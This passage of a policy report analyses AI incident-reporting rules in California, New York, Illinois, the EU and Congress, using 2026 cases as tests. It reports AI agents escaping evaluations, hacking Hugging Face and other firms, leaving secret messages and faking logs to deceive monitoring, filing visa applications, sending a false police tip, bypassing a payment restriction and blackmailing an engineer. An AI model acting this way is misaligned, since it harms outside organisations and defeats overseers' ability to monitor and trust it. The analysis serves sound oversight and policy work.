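Snow's conclusion is easy to defend for the first three kinds of incident. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody reported a death, an injury or damage on the catastrophic scale. The conclusion is less clear for kind 4 because, according to Mission Local, METR found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring. The exclusion for elicited deception may not apply, since the test was meant to measure hacking ability.

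The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents wanted only the answers to a test. A critic could reply that they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, a kind of conduct listed in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. METR published its findings on August 26, more than two weeks after the hearing, so the evidence about the logs was not yet public when Snow testified. His statement is therefore weak evidence of how the state would treat similar deception in future.

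Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that none of the other breakouts of 2026 had so far clearly met the threshold in the state laws. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of reports would be consistent with full compliance, because developers don't have to report incidents that fall below the threshold.

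It is also uncertain whether the breach was a reportable incident under EU law. OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the AI Act required a report, since the breach caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

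State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though he did not consider the work finished. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, because an incident could qualify for reporting under it in several ways. He was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in being proved right, but in criticising the narrower SB 53 he was also criticising his own compromise. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes a statement in which he and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot".

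The breach fell outside the reporting duty, but in November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over it for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The reporting threshold seems badly placed for a system meant to give early warning, since it excluded an event serious enough for the state to sue over.

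### Proposals to widen the trigger

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but on August 21 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", according to the request quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

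The word "could" makes this definition include near misses, so an agent that was about to break into a company's database might count even if somebody stopped it. But an incident must meet both parts of the definition. OpenAI's definition would not cover the visa applications that an Anthropic model filed unless they could have exposed confidential information. Nor would it cover a model that blackmailed an employee or deceived its own developer. The quoted request also includes monitoring, which helps the public only if another rule requires the developer to report what it finds.

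Newsom's proposal was broader. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hackings (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published in November, include wider incident reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Legislators would still have to decide what "full" means and, most importantly, whether it includes behaviour seen only in tests.

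GovAI recommends covering both near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. In California, covering incidents in those settings would achieve little unless near misses were covered too, because SB 53 has no general exemption for tests and three of its four kinds of incident require injury or catastrophe wherever they occur. If the legislature deleted only the exclusion for elicited deception, the Hugging Face breach would be no more clearly reportable.

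A workable compromise would require a report whenever a model's unauthorised conduct reaches a real person or an outside system, even if it began in a test. That would cover the Hugging Face incident, the visa applications and a threat to a real employee, but not the case of the fictional engineer. It would miss a model that deceived its developer without affecting anyone else, so the law would still need something like kind 4. Unless the law set a minimum threshold, developers would also have to report some harmless trespasses, such as an agent opening the wrong public web form.

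In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would exclude much more than SB 53 does. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. SB 53 excludes deception during a test only if the test was designed to elicit it, but this bill would exclude incidents in any structured test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, which leaves out models that a developer keeps for its own use.

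The bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach, although Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that breach. It might not apply because the agents began inside a structured test and ran mainly on an unreleased research model. Supporters could argue that the test ended once the agents reached another company's servers, and that a released model also took part. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion for testing to conduct that stays within the test environment.

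Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act instead lists attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, so a failed attempt could count. This wording also covers blackmail better than SB 53's clause on deception does, since a model that threatens an engineer to prevent its own replacement is arguably resisting shutdown. If the wording applied to tests without any exclusion, however, one experiment could again generate hundreds of reports.

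The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives near misses a smaller role. A near miss can prompt a developer to review its safety documents, but the code's reporting commitment covers only serious incidents. Signatories must therefore at least consider what nearly went wrong, but they decide for themselves whether it is important evidence about the model, and other developers may never hear of it.

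All the state definitions also apply only to frontier models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent reporting that also covers openly available models and the agents people build with them. It cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If someone released a worm like that, there might be no frontier developer with a duty to report it, and the first notice would probably come from its victims.

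## What the laws and bills require once an incident is discovered

A developer that discovers a reportable incident has to work out whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states' laws share a core template, but a developer that reported on the last day California allows could be 12 days late in the other two. The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and its Code of Practice gives the detailed deadlines for general-purpose models.

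### One accident under four sets of rules

Suppose a large American developer sells a frontier model in all three states and in Europe, and a laboratory in Lyon uses the model to control a furnace. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the model ignores a stop command and the furnace badly burns a technician. The laboratory emails the developer's help desk the same day. At noon on Wednesday, March 3, one of the developer's engineers finds in the logs that the model received the command and kept heating the furnace. At noon on Thursday, March 11, the developer's safety committee concludes that this was a loss of control.

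The three states can require a report of the accident in France because their definitions of a critical safety incident do not specify a location. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York.

In Illinois the report is due by noon on Saturday, March 6, 72 hours after the engineer's find. New York's deadline is probably the same. California's falls between March 16 and March 26, depending on what "discovering" means. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies have 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved, so that report is due on March 16 or 18. They have 10 days to report a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical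 infrastructure.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | Learns enough for a reasonable belief | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
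| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate notice |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement | Model, harm, chain of events and response, with a root-cause analysis later |
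| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Who else may see it | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Authorities bound by the act's confidentiality rules |
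| Open to public-records requests? | No | No | No | Confidentiality rules apply |
| Aggregated report | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 | Yearly, the first by January 2029 | None in the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty applies whether or not they sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets the deadline in days.

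### What starts the clock

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the act, as reproduced in the AGORA collection of AI laws, does not define discovery. A company may know about an event long before it concludes that the event meets the legal definition. The Lyon report is due on March 16 if the laboratory's email counts as the discovery, on March 18 if the engineer's find counts, and on March 26 if the company first has to recognise the event as a critical safety incident. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself, which could run out before a company knew anything had happened. That reading is unlikely to prevail, because the act's wording takes priority over a summary of it.

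The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. The engineer had such facts on Wednesday, which puts the deadline at March 6. A company might argue that the word "or" lets it wait for its committee to decide, which would move the deadline to March 14, but this argument seems weak because the company could then delay the deadline by delaying the decision. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide for companies, warns them not to assume that they can always wait for final confirmation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test.

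That test is harder to evade, because it depends on the facts a company has rather than on what its committee calls them. But it leaves unclear whose knowledge counts. The acts refer to what "the frontier developer" learns, and in a company with thousands of employees, one person may have read the log while another knows the legal definition. Records that nobody has read probably do not start a reporting deadline under any of the three laws. Even if the January incident that Anthropic found only in August 2026 had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have started in August.

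The National Law Review guide advises staff to write down when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when the company decided whether to report it. These notes help a company prove that it reported on time, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that a report was late. A company that expects to be late therefore has a reason not to keep them, and the reporting sections of the three acts don't require them.

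If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The Lyon furnace poses no such risk once it is unplugged. But if the same model controls furnaces in 30 other laboratories, the developer would struggle to deny that another technician might be hurt. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), citing the New York regulator's website, explains that this warning does not replace the 72-hour report. California's text is less clear because it makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour one, so a cautious company would send both reports.

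None of these provisions requires the developer to warn the 30 laboratories, where people work next to the furnaces. The authority may pass the warning on, and product-liability law may oblige the company to contact its customers.

### What goes into a report

California and New York require a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. For the Lyon accident, a company could write that a model ignored a stop command on March 1, that the furnace burned a technician, that this was a loss of control causing bodily injury, and that a customer was using the model at the time. The company would not have to identify the model version, quote the model's instructions, explain the cause or describe a remedy in the report, so an official with only this report would know less about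 the furnace accident than readers of Anthropic's system card knew about the blackmail test.

Keeping the first report short makes sense because a company seldom knows what caused an accident three days after it happens, and a long form would encourage guesses or delay. But a short report is adequate only if a fuller one follows, and all three state laws let the developer decide whether to file one.

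The Code of Practice is much more demanding. Companies that sign it commit to sending an initial report, updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report is likely to be the most useful to a regulator who wants to prevent a second accident, because it includes an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the company has noticed, such as near misses.

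New York could move closer to this without a new law. The RAISE Act authorises its regulator to consider further reporting requirements, such as information after a critical safety incident. In California and Illinois, the acts list the minimum contents of the state's form, so the agencies could presumably add questions, though it is not clear that developers would have to answer them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes sorting incident information by urgency among the early choices that California may live with for years. It also argues that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

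### Who receives it, and what the public learns

Incident reports go to a different kind of office in each state. In California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response. In New York, they go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which the state set up inside its financial regulator. In Illinois, every report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

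An emergency office is used to acting fast, but it would need to hire or borrow people who can read a model's logs. A financial regulator has experience supervising large companies that would rather not disclose their problems. Illinois's arrangement sends each report immediately to the official who can sue over it, which makes enforcement easier and probably makes companies' lawyers more careful about the wording. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a safe harbour for companies that report early and candidly.

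The recipients can pass reports on to other parts of government. In California and Illinois, they may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's office may consider such risks but does not have to, and it must consider whether the attorney general should see the report. The acts do not list other developers, customers or injured people among those who may receive a copy.

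In all three states the reports are exempt from public-records laws, so a journalist who asks for the Lyon report will not get it. California's legislature justified the exemption by finding that reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is persuasive while attackers could still exploit a weakness, but much less so for a furnace repaired a year ago. The exemption has no end date. It covers only the state's copy, so the company can still publish its own account and the technician can talk to a newspaper.

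Each state promises a yearly summary with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed, instead of the reports themselves. The Lyon accident would probably appear in the California and New York summaries of January 2028. Illinois's first summary is due by January 2029, up to 22 months after the accident. The acts direct the summaries to governors and legislators but do not specify the form in which the public will see them. New York and Illinois must also include recommendations for updating their laws.

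Anonymity is difficult when only a handful of companies train frontier models. If newspapers covered only one serious furnace accident that year, readers could identify the company from a summary of the accident even if its name were left out. To keep the company anonymous, the agency would have to describe the accident vaguely, perhaps as "one loss of control causing injury", and a laboratory with a similar furnace could learn very little from that. The summaries also have to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets. They may be useful for counting incidents from year to year, but they are a poor way to warn others.

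### Reports from outside the company

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident in all three states, using a form with the same questions. The Lyon technician could fill in the date and describe the injury, but would find it harder to explain why the incident qualifies, because the technician cannot see whether the model received the stop command or the button was broken. The agencies in all three states may leave a report from the public unread, and the acts do not require them to reply to the sender.

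These reports could still help an agency notice when a developer hasn't reported an incident. If the technician wrote to Illinois on March 2 and the company had sent nothing by the following week, an official could ask the company about that specific incident. But the agency would have to be willing to investigate reports it has no duty to read.

An employee of the developer has more protection than a technician at another company. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response. The engineer who found the furnace log might not belong to this group, but California's general whistleblower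 law would still cover a report that the company had broken the law.

### The penalty for silence

In California, a large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, gives the same two figures for Illinois in a fact sheet. Only the state attorneys general can seek these penalties. The New York and Illinois acts give injured people no right to sue over a missing report, although the technician could still sue over the burn under other laws.

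The duty to report covers every frontier developer, but the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to large ones, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company with $400 million in revenue and a frontier model would break the law by not reporting the Lyon accident, but neither act provides a fine for it. Young companies with little revenue and a lot of computing power are most likely to be in this position.

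These fines are small for the largest companies. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to report, the fine had to exceed $180 million before reporting became the less expensive choice. The state penalties are all far below that. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, exceeds it for companies with turnover above $6 billion. The Commission could impose much less, but the EU is the only one of the four jurisdictions where the fine alone could change the company's decision.

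New York also has a small daily penalty for large developers that fail to file a required disclosure statement listing their addresses, their main owners and three people the state can contact. After a hearing, the regulator can charge a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The National Law Review guide reports that the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. The unit may do more for compliance than the size of the penalties, by raising the chance that somebody notices a violation.

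### Duties that do not wait for an incident

Most of what the state laws require is due whether or not an incident occurs, and it consists mainly of three kinds of document.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework covers ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its security for unreleased model weights, its response to critical safety incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. A developer that breaks its own framework can face the same penalty as one that fails to report. In California, the framework must explain how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects, while in New York it must describe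 "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks. Illinois does not require a framework until January 2028, when developers must also begin hiring independent auditors.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this is enough. The required items do not include the system prompt, the training data or the number of runs in a test, so a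 company could comply fully and still leave readers unable to judge a result like Anthropic's blackmail rate. Only Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make companies' claims easier to compare.

**The confidential summary of internal use.** Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The transparency report is required only when a model is released, which the laws define as making it available to a third party for use, so a company can run a model on its own staff's work for months without publishing anything. California lets the company set a different schedule for the summaries by notifying the state in writing, while New York and Illinois must approve any change. DIGIT's guidance makes each summary due 30 days after the end of the quarter. These summaries are exempt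 from public-records laws too, and the agencies must restrict access to them even among their own staff.

A developer that found its unreleased model falsifying logs during ordinary work might decide that this fell just short of a critical safety incident. It could still have to describe the behaviour in a summary if it had assessed what the behaviour meant for catastrophic risk. The state might not learn about it for up to four months, because the summary covers a three-month quarter and the developer has another month to file it.

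SB 53, like its two successors, also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, and they must keep the full text for five years, so investigators could later compare the two versions.

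### High-risk systems in Europe, and duties elsewhere

The EU's second reporting duty requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps to diagnose patients or select job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* describes guidance from September 2025 under which the deadlines again run from two to 15 days. The guidance counts indirect harm. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the patient's injury can be a serious incident even though a human made the decision. To avoid duplicate paperwork, providers whose systems are already subject to equivalent duties under certain other EU laws generally have to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

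The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For now, the rules for general-purpose models are the main source of compulsory AI incident reports in Europe.

South Korea and China also have binding rules, though they cover somewhat different events. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the results to the science ministry. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines than any of the American rules. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most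 other network operators have four. The Chinese rules would probably require a report, most likely from the victim, if an AI agent broke into a Chinese company's servers, but they would not require one if an AI system blackmailed an employee.

### Federal demands without a federal law

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department began requiring companies to submit safety test results before releasing models that posed national-security risks, according to Axios' *Biden administration is officially collecting safety information from some AI model operators* (2024). The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over the economy. Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation, and the department declined to name the companies involved. The requirement came from an executive order by President Biden, which President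 Trump revoked in January 2025.

The current administration returned to the subject in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip mentioned earlier. The White House Super Intelligence Force, a working group headed by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, declared that reporting and remedying such incidents is a national-security duty, not a voluntary step (UA.News, *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Axios).

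RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* adds that companies must report incidents immediately, cooperate with the institutions affected and with federal and state law enforcement, and compensate those harmed. The task force warned that it would not tolerate late reports but specified no penalty.

Such a statement can influence companies that want government contracts or expect the government to have a say in their next release. However, it is not a statute, and it leaves open the same question as the word "discovering" in SB 53. Anthropic's model submitted one of the applications in May and 19 in August, and the company detected the incidents at the end of September. "Immediately" can only mean immediately after a company finds out, so even a company that fully complied would have reported the May application more than four months after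 it was submitted.

Later in October, three federal agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, issued recommended practices. These contain the definitions of "control incident" and "control near-miss" set out earlier, which are broader than anything in the state laws but not binding. The federal government's demand for immediate reports also had no stated penalty. In late November, Tam still described the administration's approach as largely voluntary.

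### The bills in Congress

Several bills would make incident reporting a legal requirement. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act covers only reporting, while the others include it in a larger system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these broader bills as they stood on December 4. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR bill and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator would run an evaluation programme for advanced AI and could block dangerous models.

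A California official who learned that the Lyon model was still controlling 30 furnaces could read the report and forward it, but SB 53 gives the office no power to stop the model. Any of the three bills would let a federal regulator act on dangerous models. MONITOR goes furthest, because it would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. A company that needs the regulator's approval for its next model has a strong reason not to be caught hiding an incident with the last one, whatever the fine, but it might also have more reason to hide an incident just before an approval.

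Anthropic's draft also includes incident reports, but critics found the rest of it weak. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the version leaked in October is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. On November 30 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a further outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, government authority to block unsafe models, and independent evaluators inside companies with access like that of employees. These evaluators could learn of an incident without waiting for the company to report it.

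None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will hold majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees interest in both parties but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. For at least most of 2027, developers' enforceable reporting duties in the United States will probably come from the states.

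### Could federal rules replace the state ones?

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). According to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*, the order threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules, and the legal challenges to state laws were to rest on free-speech and interstate-commerce grounds. Congress could override state law outright, but this has become less likely for now. The original FRONTIER bill would have displaced some state reporting rules, but Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three leading bills would now override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift.

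Each state's law lets the state accept a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" in place of its own reporting rule, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it violates state law if it fails to do so. A state could therefore make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against the companies that chose it. New York would still receive a copy of every report sent to the federal authorities. SB 53 has no such requirement, so California could enforce a duty to file reports without receiving them. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

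## How the incidents of 2026 came to light

During 2026, AI models being tested repeatedly reached the real systems of companies and public bodies that had no part in the tests. No state law clearly required developers to report these incidents. They therefore show how disclosure works when developers, victims, journalists and government testers largely decide for themselves what to say.

### The breach of Hugging Face

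Hugging Face, the victim in the best-documented case, was the first to disclose it. According to OpenAI, between July 11 and 13 agents running on its models executed code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK, citing Hugging Face's reconstruction, reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets.

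On July 16, Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and that the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved, but considered a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, and both implied that someone had intended the attack. On July 20, when the public still did not know the source, Axios described the breach in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

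On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach there had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in their research systems, which they had no reason to connect with Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked the company about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its breach. The two companies then realized that they were probably investigating the same event.

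OpenAI told the public the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the authorities.

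OpenAI staff had seen parts of this behaviour much earlier. Around May 26, an internal team observed agents exchanging messages and gaining internet access they were not supposed to have. On June 27, an alert led responders to agents misusing a shared software service during a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI reported a flaw to the service's maker on July 6 and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's report that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

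When OpenAI "learned" of the incident depends on how much it had to know. On July 20, nine days after the intrusion at Hugging Face began, OpenAI linked it to its own agents and informed Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew on July 5, before the intrusion started, that its agents had seized control of a system without permission. A report at that point would have described a near miss and might have prompted someone to ask whether the tests should resume.

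OpenAI first described the agents' secret message board on August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, and published a 37-page technical report on August 26 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The report also revealed, 92 days after the event, that agents had used other people's exposed credentials in May to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July breach.

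OpenAI also revised its earlier statements to add that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, argues that silently changing a claim would be a sign that public reporting had failed, but that issuing dated corrections is not. That seems right, especially because the first statements were urgent. By Dubach's dates, Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access on July 13 and did not know whose agents they were for the next week.

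### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began searching its records for similar events on July 23 because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. By July 24 it had found that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations, first in April. It notified the organisations and its testing partner, Irregular, on July 27, and the public on July 30. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything.

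Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and used what it collected to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

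Anthropic published within a week of finding the incidents, but some of what it wrote turned out to be too generous to the models. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed.

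The later assessment also changed other parts of the July account. It says that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, while the July post had not mentioned any deletion. Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured because the research model, its newest, stopped when it realised that its target was real. When researchers re-ran that transcript from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

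The three organisations needed to secure their systems, so speed mattered more to them than a correct explanation. Customers deciding whether to trust Claude with their own systems, however, had a misleading first explanation for more than a month. Notifying victims quickly and publishing a fuller analysis later would serve both groups, provided that the early notice identifies which conclusions are provisional. Anthropic did say in July that its post reflected its current understanding.

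The first search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it while gathering transcripts for METR, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The scan found no other case as serious as these four. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply of evaluations. If somebody had noticed the January incident at the time, Anthropic and its partner might have found the open internet connection before the incidents that began in April.

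Anthropic then looked for less serious conduct and found that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports, citing the police, that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told them on October 7. A spam filter had stopped the tip before any homicide investigator saw it.

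The same search uncovered the 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them, according to a spokesman cited in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates both batches to 2026. If the August 2025 date is right, 19 of the applications stayed undisclosed for over a year.

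Anthropic's October 9 report grouped the new cases into four types of unintended behaviour and, at the request of some of the outside organisations involved, named none of them, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Later that month Axios disclosed that one of the cases concerned figures on registered voters in the US state of Georgia. Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a payment restriction to reach the publicly available totals, but said it had not accessed individual voter records, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуствен интелект заобиколи защитата и достигна до данни за избирателите в САЩ*.

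### Incidents that other testers and developers reported

The UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers in this case had deliberately given the model internet access. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also acted without authorisation, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026).

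Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that the institute counted unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. Anthropic's rate is nearly 2,000 times lower, but the two are not directly comparable. Anthropic's total covered runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and its first search missed some. Anthropic also counted only break-ins, whereas an unauthorised action can be much less serious. Cross also lists a Meta case among the companies' own disclosures.

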